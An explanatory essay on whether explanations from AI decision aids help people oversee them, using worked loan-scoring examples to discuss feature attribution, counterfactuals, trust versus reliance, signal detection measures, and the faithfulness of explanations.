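# Explainable and Interactive AI: Do Explanations Help People Oversee Automated Systems?

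## From explaining outputs to working with the system

Explainable AI (XAI) is research into methods that show people why an AI system produced an output, or how the system works in general. Interactive AI covers systems whose users can deliberately influence how the system works, beyond receiving outputs and explanations. Both deal largely with decision aids, which are software that makes a recommendation to a person who must decide what to do with it. For example, a bank's software scores a loan application, and a loan officer decides whether to approve it. In radiology, a classifier marks a chest image as showing a collapsed lung, and a radiologist writes the report.

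Many decision aids run on black-box models. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, use the term for a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but whose way of getting from one to the other is unknown or too complicated to follow. They add that opacity depends on the observer. The same model may be understandable to its engineers and opaque to a doctor, though large neural networks are opaque to nearly everyone.

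One way around this is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. The other is to keep the opaque model and compute an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Researchers have put more effort into the second approach, partly because the most accurate methods are often the hardest to read. Gunning and Aha drew a well-known graph of this trade-off in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, but they labelled it "notional" and plotted no measurements on it.

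### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a bank scores applicants with this formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Income is in tens of thousands of pounds, and the bank approves anyone who scores 5 or more. An applicant who earns £40,000 and has missed two payments scores 2 × 4 − 3 × 2 = 2, so the bank refuses the loan. This formula is short enough to read without help, so it is easy to see what each kind of explanation keeps and leaves out.

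**Feature attribution** divides the output among the inputs, measured from a starting point. Here that is the average applicant, with an income of 3.5, half a missed payment and a score of 5.5. The refused applicant's income contributes 2 × (4 − 3.5) = +1, and the missed payments contribute −3 × (2 − 0.5) = −4.5. Adding both to 5.5 gives the applicant's actual score of 2. This calculation follows the rule for linear models with independent inputs in Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Their method, SHAP, also handles models that are not simple sums. In these models, an input's contribution depends on which other inputs are already known, so SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. The exact calculation is slow, so in practice people use approximations.

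The contributions depend on the starting point. Compared with someone who earns the same £40,000 and has never missed a payment, the applicant's income contributes nothing and the missed payments contribute −6. Both sets of numbers are correct explanations of the same refusal by the same model.

A **counterfactual explanation** describes a change to the facts, ideally the smallest one, that would have led to a different result. For example, the applicant would have scored 5 and got the loan with one fewer missed payment. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the idea in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. None of this requires seeing inside the model. There is usually more than one counterfactual. This applicant would also have scored 5 with an income of £55,000 and both missed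 payments still on file. Which change is smaller depends on how one weighs £15,000 against a missed payment, and Wachter and colleagues leave that choice open. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, since the smallest change may be one that the person cannot make, such as having paid last year's bill on time.

An **example-based explanation** presents other cases for comparison. The officer might see an earlier applicant with an income of £42,000 and two missed payments, who scored 2.4 and was also refused. Some versions add a contrasting case. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017) shows a design from Rutgers University that justifies labelling a photograph of a face "angry" by setting it beside similar and dissimilar faces. Examples are easy to understand, but the reader has to work out which similarity mattered. An officer who sees only the earlier refusal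 could reasonably conclude that the bank refuses everyone who earns about £40,000.

### How the field got here

People worried about how well humans can oversee automated systems before any of these methods existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. Much of the remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. People are bad at both. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Operators' skills also fade from lack of practice, so the person who has to take over in an emergency may by then be inexperienced.

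Bainbridge thought it a more serious irony that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check its work. A person cannot verify a decision in real time if the computer considers more factors, and does so faster, than people can. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She also made an early case for something like explainable AI. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer has to use methods and criteria they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient. This is a stricter requirement than post-hoc explanation because it constrains how the system makes decisions.

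Early AI programs worked by logical inference and could print a trace of their steps, though Gunning and Aha judge that these traces fell short of what users needed. The machine-learning models that replaced them offered no such trace, so in the 2010s researchers developed many methods for explaining these models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced a landmark method, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of a case, runs the black-box model on all of them, and fits a simple formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP and counterfactual explanations followed in 2017. Afroogh and colleagues credit the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, with making explanation a compliance matter too, although Wachter and colleagues argued that the regulation contains no legally binding right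 to an explanation.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme in May 2017 that gave the field its name and much of its direction. The programme aimed for users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Gunning's slides show its priorities. They list questions a user might ask an AI system, from "Why did you do that?" to "How do I correct an error?" In the slides' picture of a future explainable system, the last question is matched with "I know why you erred", so the user understands the error but is given no way to fix it. The programme's scheme for measuring success listed correcting errors as "extra credit".

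DARPA took testing on people seriously. Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)* counts 12,700 participants across the programme's user studies. Such tests were much rarer elsewhere. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human evaluation in their titles or abstracts. When the team read those papers, they found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had carried one out.

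The figure is probably far too low. The search terms included "user evaluation" and "human feedback" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, so the search could miss a paper whose abstract used only that phrase. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model read 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and 11% included user studies. The model's answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a small sample. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 300 conference papers in which one in five tested their methods with users. A tenth to a fifth is a safer estimate for the big conferences, and the share is higher at venues devoted to human-computer interaction. Most papers that offer explanations never check whether the explanations help anyone, and some that do check do it poorly. Suh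 and colleagues describe evaluations in which people were only asked whether they found the method explainable, yes or no.

Researchers have turned to interaction partly because they are dissatisfied with this record. In *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) object that explainable AI treats the user as a passive recipient. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that explanations rarely lead to any action. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their workflows, though about three quarters still called them moderately or significantly helpful. Turek reports that in DARPA's own work, letting people advise a self-driving system through written rules raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved, though more trust doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

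Afroogh and colleagues would go further and replace explainable AI with what they call "Interactive AI". They use the term more narrowly than usual, chiefly to mean that qualified experts should test and certify a system's performance. By contrast, Sundar (2026) argues in *Less Interaction But More Explanation* that AI agents, which carry out whole tasks for a user, call for less routine back-and-forth and more explanation.

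### The argument for explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the hope behind all this with a doctor. A model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME lists the sneezing and the headache as reasons for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as a reason against it. The doctor knows medicine, so she can look at the reasons and decide whether to accept the prediction. The hope rests on four premises:

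1. The explanation is true of the model.
2. It is enough to tell right outputs from wrong ones.
3. The person actually uses it.
4. The person who reads it can act on it.

If all four hold, the explanation improves human oversight, meaning the deliberate monitoring of a system by people who can intervene to reduce harm.

Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. Suppose the bank's model also uses the applicant's postcode, but the explanation leaves it out. The officer checks the income and the missed payments, confirms both, and approves a refusal that was actually based on the postcode. The first premise has failed, so checking the explanation carefully does not protect the officer from this mistake.

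The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because an explanation can describe the model accurately without showing whether the model is right. The −4.5 for missed payments is exact, but the officer can't use it to judge whether this applicant would repay without knowing something more, such as that one of the missed payments was a clerical error. Turek describes a user study in which radiologists saw example-based explanations of a classifier for collapsed lungs. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting the condition itself.

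Bainbridge noted that plants made operators log readings to keep them alert, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A loan officer with sixty files to clear may read an explanation just as inattentively. Even an officer who reads it carefully and spots the clerical error can't prevent the mistake without the authority to change the outcome.

The four premises are meant to be sufficient together, but they may not all be necessary. Moshkovitz and colleagues allow that the first, that an explanation is true of the model, may be unnecessary when the reader only wants to know whether to rely on one particular output. A sound argument for an answer might help such a reader even if the model reached the answer some other way. Dividing the argument into four premises is still useful when an experiment finds that explanations did not help, because researchers can then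 ask which premise failed.

Interactive AI is meant to fix the premises that fail. An officer who doubts the explanation could check it against the model by changing the missed payments from two to one and seeing the score rise to 5. The software could withhold its score until she has recorded her own judgement, so that she has to think about the case. The bank could also let her correct the applicant's record, or even the formula. Changing the formula is the most powerful option and the easiest to get wrong. If she halves the weight on missed payments, the refused applicant reaches 5 and gets the loan, but so does someone who earns £55,000 and has missed four payments, whom the old formula scored at −1.

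## Trust, reliance and oversight are different things

Suppose the bank adds explanations to its loan software and wants to know whether its officers now supervise the software better. It could ask the officers how much they trust the software, count how often they accept its recommendations, or have an auditor work out how many of its mistakes they stopped. Researchers have often used one of these measures in place of another, which is risky because explanations can raise one while lowering another.

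### Trust and trustworthiness

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will serve their goals when they are vulnerable and the outcome is uncertain. The agent can be another person or a machine. The definition includes vulnerability because someone who doesn't depend on a machine doesn't need to trust it.

Other researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which examines how people choose among AI advisers, uses this definition. Lee and See object that it mixes trust up with other influences on behaviour, because willingness to act also depends on factors such as workload and self-confidence. They propose instead that beliefs about a system shape a person's attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.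 Trust is the attitude, and reliance is the behaviour, chiefly whether the person accepts or overrides an output.

A system's trustworthiness is how well it would actually serve a person's goals. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

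A person's trust can also match a system's average accuracy but be wrong for particular groups of cases. Suppose the bank's software is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 65% of self-employed ones, and the two groups are the same size. An officer who thinks it is right 80% of the time has the correct overall figure. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has good calibration but poor resolution, because it stays the same while the software's accuracy differs widely between the groups. She will check decisions about self-employed applicants too little and waste effort checking those about salaried ones. An explanation that only raises or lowers her overall trust can't fix this problem.

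### Automation bias and honest mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestions and discount contrary information, even when it is correct. It can lead people to act on bad advice, as when an officer turns down an applicant on the software's recommendation although the payslip in the file contradicts it. It can also lead them to miss what the system misses. If the software fails to flag a forged payslip, an officer who has stopped looking at payslips won't notice the forgery either. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that people are especially prone to default to an AI's suggestion when they know it generally outperforms them and they are short of time.

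Overreliance means accepting wrong outputs. It is an outcome, and automation bias is only one of its possible causes. A person may also accept an error because nothing in the case file reveals it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all of an AI's errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow an AI that performs better than the person on average and never follow one that performs worse. Someone who follows a better AI under this policy will accept some wrong outputs without being biased. A count of accepted errors therefore sets an upper limit on the harm done by automation bias but doesn't measure the bias itself.

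### What oversight adds

After a seminar spanning computer science, psychology, philosophy and law, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) defined human oversight more fully in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their definition, people monitor an AI system used for a specific task and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law require it. Oversight is deliberate, meaning that an organisation has assigned and trained someone to do it, so a clerk who happens to spot a strange refusal is not practising oversight. Gaube and colleagues judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) sets a broader test, which requires "a tangible, positive impact on outcomes" and counts fairness and accountability as well as the prevention of harm.

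Oversight can have three aims, which Gaube and colleagues present as increasingly demanding:

- *Handover*: people take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. They need to know enough about the situation to do this safely.
- *Error detection*: people identify inadequate outputs and decide whether to override them.
- *Synergy*: the person and the AI together do better than whichever of the two is better alone. For this, people have to override wrong outputs and also leave right ones alone.

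The framework places people who use an AI system to do a job in a "task layer" and people who watch over that job in an "oversight layer". In a hospital, for example, the radiologists who read the AI's flags on head scans are in the task layer, and the senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer. The two layers are hard to separate. Gaube and colleagues' own example of real-time oversight is a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. The loan officer also both uses the software to do her job and checks it. Experiments on explanations mostly study people like her, so they provide little evidence about slower forms of oversight, such as a designer noticing over many cases that a model's performance is drifting and retraining it.

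A person can distrust a system and still rely on it without overseeing it. Suppose an officer thinks the software is poor but has sixty files to clear by five o'clock, so he accepts everything. In a survey he would report low trust, yet he will not stop any errors. Lee and See describe the reverse, where operators trust an automatic system and intend to use it but don't have time to switch it on. Reliance without trust can also be more considered than the officer's. Schemmer and colleagues point out that a person may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude, after thinking about it, that taking the advice is the best option available.

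Another officer overrides one recommendation in five at random. If the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, he will on average catch 4 of its 20 errors and wrongly override 16 of its 80 correct answers. That leaves 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if he had accepted everything. A manager who looked only at the override rate might be pleased, because the officer accepts 80% of the recommendations of a system that is right 80% of the time.

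An officer who spots every error still can't help applicants if the software sends out its refusals before she can respond. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm creates an illusion of human control. Experiments can miss this problem, because the same officer would get a perfect score in a laboratory study that let her press an "override" button.

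### What trust questionnaires miss

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are right and overriding those that are wrong. They conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people achieve it. A rating reflects a general impression of a system, but people decide whether to rely on it case by case. People may also rate a system highly because it agrees with them, even if both are wrong. And like the rushed officer, they may have to rely on a system they don't much trust.

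Trust ratings are somewhat related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and believing the AI were more likely to follow its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed the advice. That may be enough to help a company predict whether staff will use a new tool, but it is a weak basis for claims about oversight. Even with a perfect correlation, the scores would only predict how often people follow the AI, while good oversight depends on which recommendations they follow.

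Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how a trust questionnaire can miss a change in behaviour. Their 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine with advice from an AI, and about half also saw explanations of that advice. The average trust rating was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. But participants who saw explanations switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 39% of such cases, compared with 30% for those who didn't. The difference is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05), so it needs replicating. One of the questionnaire's four items also seems ill-suited to a classifier of hotel reviews, since it asked whether people trusted the AI to keep their best interests in mind.

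Measuring behaviour is better, but some behavioural measures have the same problem. Eight of the 22 experiments reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. The rushed officer would score 100% for agreement. Sixteen experiments reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, which seems much closer to what a bank or a hospital wants to know but can still be misleading about oversight.

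### More accurate, with fewer errors caught

Suppose an officer handles 100 applications using software that recommends the right decision for 80 of them. She can only approve or refuse, so overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it, and overriding a right one causes an error. She sees no explanations for these applications, then handles 100 similar ones with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
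|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 72 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 8 = 80 | 78 + 4 = 82 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% |

Her accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, while her catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that she overrides, falls by half. Both changes occur because she accepts more of the system's outputs, whether right or wrong. Most of them are right, so she gains more accuracy from leaving those alone than she loses by missing errors.

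Without explanations, she reaches 80% accuracy by fixing eight mistakes and introducing eight of her own, so the rushed officer would match her accuracy without reading a file. If accuracy were all that mattered, the bank would not need her review.

Whether the explanations help depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Without them, she misses 12 errors and wrongly overrides 8 correct answers. With them, she misses 16 errors and wrongly overrides 2 correct answers. If all mistakes are equally serious, the explanations help, because they reduce the total from 20 to 18. If missing an error is *k* times as bad as overriding a correct answer, the weighted totals are 12*k* + 8 without explanations and 16*k* + 2 with them, which are equal when *k* is 1.5. Above that, the explanations do harm. In many settings where lawmakers want human oversight, people would put *k* well above 1.5, since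 the person is there to catch the system's failures.

The example also casts doubt on the idea that the aims of oversight form a ladder. If the officer would get 70 cases right on her own and the software gets 80, the pair's 82 beats both, so they have achieved synergy. Synergy is the most demanding aim on Gaube and colleagues' list, yet the explanations that helped the pair reach it made the officer worse at the aim below it.

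Berger and colleagues found a similar trade-off in real decisions, although explanations weren't the cause. They used ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. They compared the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides, with one in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. They simulated the second arrangement using the answers of people who had worked without AI. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, however, the second arrangement led to the correct decision about 12 percentage points less often than the usual one. It might therefore suit a hospital that mainly wants more correct diagnoses better than one that wants protection against the AI's mistakes.

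Combined scores for "appropriate reliance" can hide the same thing, because they add the correct outputs people accepted to the wrong outputs they overrode. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2 to 4 points. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Separating judgement from readiness to accept

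The officer in the example might have become better or worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones, or she might just have become more willing to accept outputs. Signal detection theory separates these two changes. Psychologists developed it for tasks such as deciding whether a faint stimulus was present, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying it to human oversight.

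The theory assumes that each recommendation makes the officer suspicious to some degree, and that she overrides it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations make her more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The theory also assumes that her suspicion follows a bell curve for correct recommendations and another of the same width for wrong ones. Her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Her criterion, *c*, is the position of her threshold, measured from the midpoint between the centres. A higher criterion means that she needs more suspicion before she overrides.

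Both can be worked out from two rates. *H* is the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, which is her catch rate, and *F* is the share of right outputs that she overrides by mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the formulas in this form, with the AI's errors as the signal:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Without explanations, *H* is 8/20 = 0.4 and *F* is 8/80 = 0.1, so d′ = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03 and *c* = 0.77. With explanations, *H* is 4/20 = 0.2 and *F* is 2/80 = 0.025, so d′ = −0.84 + 1.96 = 1.12 and *c* = 1.40.

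Her sensitivity (d′) rose only from 1.03 to 1.12, while her criterion nearly doubled to 1.40. The explanations made her readier to accept outputs without making her much better at judging them. If only the criterion had changed, her accuracy would still have reached about 81.5%, so most of the two-point gain needed no improvement in judgement. The small rise in d′ may not be real, because there were only 20 wrong outputs and catching one more would have raised it from 1.12 to 1.29.

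The officer who overrides at random has equal rates, *H* = *F* = 0.2, so his d′ is zero. The rushed officer is harder to score, because both of his rates are zero and z(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a standard fix, which adds a half to each count and one to each total. This fix distorts d′ when right outputs greatly outnumber wrong ones, and would give the rushed officer a d′ of 0.52 although he hasn't looked at anything. Experimenters avoid this by including plenty of wrong outputs and pooling results over many cases.

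The theory also gives the best criterion for any weighting of the two kinds of mistake, missing an error and spoiling a right answer. If both are equally serious, the officer should override only when what she sees is at least four times as likely to accompany a wrong output as a right one, because right outputs are four times as common here. For a person with her sensitivity, that puts the best criterion at about 1.35 without explanations and 1.24 with them. Her actual criterion was 0.77 without explanations, so she overrode too freely, and it is 1.40 with them, so she is now slightly too reluctant to override. If missing an error is four times as serious as spoiling a right answer, the two factors of four cancel out and the best criterion is 0. By that standard she accepted outputs too readily without explanations, and she accepts them even more readily with them. *Measuring the Human Contribution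 When AI Is Allowed* defines overreliance in a similar way, as a criterion too lenient towards the AI's work for what is at stake.

Researchers disagree about which response counts as "yes", so published figures need to be read with care. Berger and colleagues treat accepting advice as the "yes", so a person who accepts readily has a negative criterion. Under their convention, the officer's d′ values would be the same, but her criteria would be −0.77 and −1.40. They also count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In those cases, averaged over the ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Putting those averages into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.4 and a criterion of about +0.6, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad and tended to keep their own answers. This doesn't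 fit well with the common picture of people deferring to machines, although people who have already formed an opinion are presumably harder to sway than those who see the AI's answer first.

### Counting changes of mind

When a person accepts a right output, they may have recognised that it was right, or they may have been going to give the same answer anyway. Schemmer and colleagues separate these possibilities by asking for an answer before showing the advice. They then look only at cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right, and compute two ratios:

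relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = times the person held firm ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Suppose an officer starts out wrong in 20 cases where the software is right, and switches to the software's answer in 14 of them. His relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.7. In another 10 cases he starts out right and the software is wrong, and he keeps his answer in 4. His relative self-reliance is 4/10 = 0.4. A perfect score is 1 on both measures.

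The officer switches to the software's answer 70% of the time when it is right. He also switches 60% of the time when it is wrong, since he holds firm in only 4 of those cases out of 10. Whether the software is right therefore makes little difference to him. The 0.7 alone doesn't show this, which is why Schemmer and colleagues report the ratios as a pair. An officer can raise relative AI reliance to 1 by always giving way, or relative self-reliance to 1 by never giving way.

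The ratios leave out every case in which the person and the AI initially agreed, and those cases can matter most for oversight. Suppose the officer's 30 disagreements with the software are part of 100 cases. In 60 of the others, he and the software are both right, and in the remaining 10, both are wrong. He has stopped 4 of the software's 20 errors, so his catch rate is only 0.2, although his relative self-reliance is 0.4. Shared mistakes like these are common. In Berger and colleagues' data, the second person who broke ties without seeing the AI's advice rejected its wrong answer only 47% of the time, which suggests that cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. Shared mistakes are also hard to notice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely.

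Asking for a first answer may also change what the experimenter is trying to measure. Someone who has already thought about the case and committed to an answer is in a different position from an officer who opens a file and finds the software's recommendation at the top. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, experimenters asked for a first answer in at least part of the work. Those results apply most directly to workplaces that also ask for one.

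Researchers have also not settled on this way of counting. Ten of the experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Another ten measured only whether people's final decisions followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of their first answer. In the last two, researchers classified all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the AI's influence had helped or hurt. The same group of people can score better or worse depending on the method, so comparing headline figures for "appropriate reliance" across papers is often a mistake.

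### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

The officer who switches in 14 of 20 cases and holds firm in 4 of 10 makes 60 + 14 + 4 = 78 correct decisions out of 100. He would have made 70 on his own, and the software alone would have made 80. Because he does worse than the software alone, he seems to rely on it too little. Yet he also replaced six correct answers with the software's wrong ones, which looks like relying on it too much.

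Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that this kind of contradiction comes from using one number to measure two problems. A person may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or may follow it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. To separate these problems, Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which they go with the AI. They then compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and makes the best possible choice in each case between the person's first answer and the AI's.

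The comparison uses four scores. Assume for simplicity that the files contain enough to reveal who is right in every disagreement.

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, here 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. With every disagreement settled correctly, it is 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.
- The constrained benchmark is what the ideal decision-maker would score if they had to follow the AI exactly as often as the officer did.
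- The officer's actual score is 78.

The officer went with the software in 14 + 6 = 20 of the 30 disagreements. The ideal decision-maker would also go with it in 20, namely the 20 where it was right. The constrained benchmark is therefore 90 as well. Guo and colleagues divide the shortfall into two parts and express each as a fraction of the possible gain, which is benchmark minus baseline, or 10 points:

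reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ possible gain = (90 − 90) ÷ 10 = 0

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ possible gain = (90 − 78) ÷ 10 = 1.2

The officer relies on the software exactly as often as he should, but his whole loss comes from relying on it in the wrong cases. The loss is greater than 1 because he finishes below the baseline. Training him to be more sceptical or more trusting would not address how he chooses cases.

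Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations had improved people's results when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues suspected was due to overreliance. The reanalysis showed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their results only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people see where the AI is likely to succeed or fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

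The method can also show that an experiment left little room for synergy. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining their judgments with the AI's. Participants could hardly have achieved synergy with or without explanations, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about whether explanations work.

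The benchmark is the weak point. Real files don't always contain enough information to show who is right, and when nearly every case is unique, researchers can't observe how often the AI would be right in cases just like it. Guo and colleagues calculate their main figures as if the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen the recorded outcomes. That sets the benchmark too high and can make people look worse at telling cases apart than they are. Their conclusions held when they checked them with a cautious version of the benchmark that groups similar cases together.

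An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from an explanation. Guo and colleagues note that an explanation is derived from the case and the AI's recommendation, and an ideal decision-maker has already taken both fully into account. If explanations improve oversight, they must do so by helping ordinary decision-makers notice something they would otherwise have missed.

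## Is the explanation true of the model?

The method used to explain a model can misdescribe it. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, developers can train a second program to imitate explanations written by people, then attach its text to the model's outputs. The text will read well, but it isn't based on the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case, because the judge mistakes the explanation for the model's reasoning and the ruling has legal consequences.

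People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. They are equally wary of designers' claims that a model is inherently interpretable, since those claims also need testing.

### A false explanation that predicts well

Suppose the bank's software ignores missed payments. It takes 6 points off everyone who lives in Northside, a district where many people have missed payments, and none off anyone else. A hundred people apply, all earning £40,000, so each starts with 8 points and needs 5.

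| | Missed two payments | Missed none | Software's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northside | 36 | 4 | Refuses all 40 |
| Elsewhere | 6 | 54 | Approves all 60 |

If we explain these decisions with the old formula, which takes off 3 points per missed payment, the formula matches the decision for 36 + 54 = 90 of the 100 applicants. Researchers call this agreement fidelity. The explanation has a fidelity of 90%, but it describes the mechanism wrongly in all 100 cases.

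The explanation does little harm to an officer who only wants to know whether one of the 36 is likely to repay, because the missed payments are real and relevant. But it will mislead her if she uses it to predict what the software will do. If she discovers that both missed payments were clerical errors and corrects the file, she will expect the score to rise from 2 to 8, but it will stay at 2. A colleague checking whether the bank penalises people for where they live will find no sign of it among the refusals except the four Northside applicants with clean records, and could easily put those down to a glitch.

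In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately built a misleading explanation. Their black-box model made bail decisions using prohibited features such as race or gender, and they gave some participants an explanation that hid this. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model with the misleading explanation than with none, although the model made the same decisions in both cases.

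### Testing without reading the model's mind

Researchers often test an explanation by removing the inputs it presents as important and checking whether the output changes. Deleting the missed payments from a Northside file leaves the score at 2, which shows that the explanation is false. Researchers also remove the inputs that supposedly don't matter, which should change nothing if the explanation is true, but deleting the postcode from this file turns the refusal into an approval.

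A true explanation can fail the same test. Suppose a different model refuses anyone who has a missed payment or a court judgment for debt, and an applicant has both. Removing only one doesn't change the decision, because the other is still enough for a refusal. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations of this type are based on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, which isn't true of this model.

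*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed testing saliency maps, which are heat maps marking the pixels in an image that supposedly mattered to a model, by damaging the model. The team replaced a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and checked whether the maps changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes can't reflect what the trained network learned. A second test compared the maps with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed, because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data.

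*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened that conclusion by finding that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. This makes sense because an ordinary photograph may contain only one thing worth highlighting, whichever network processes it. Even a pass is weak evidence that a map is right, because it shows only that the map depends on the model.

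### A limit on feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a whole family of methods can fail at a job people often give them. Methods in the family have two properties:

- *Completeness*: the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a comparison group. In the original loan formula, +1 and −4.5 took the score from the average of 5.5 down to 2.
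- *Linearity*: if a model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the contribution it would have if considered alone.

SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks.

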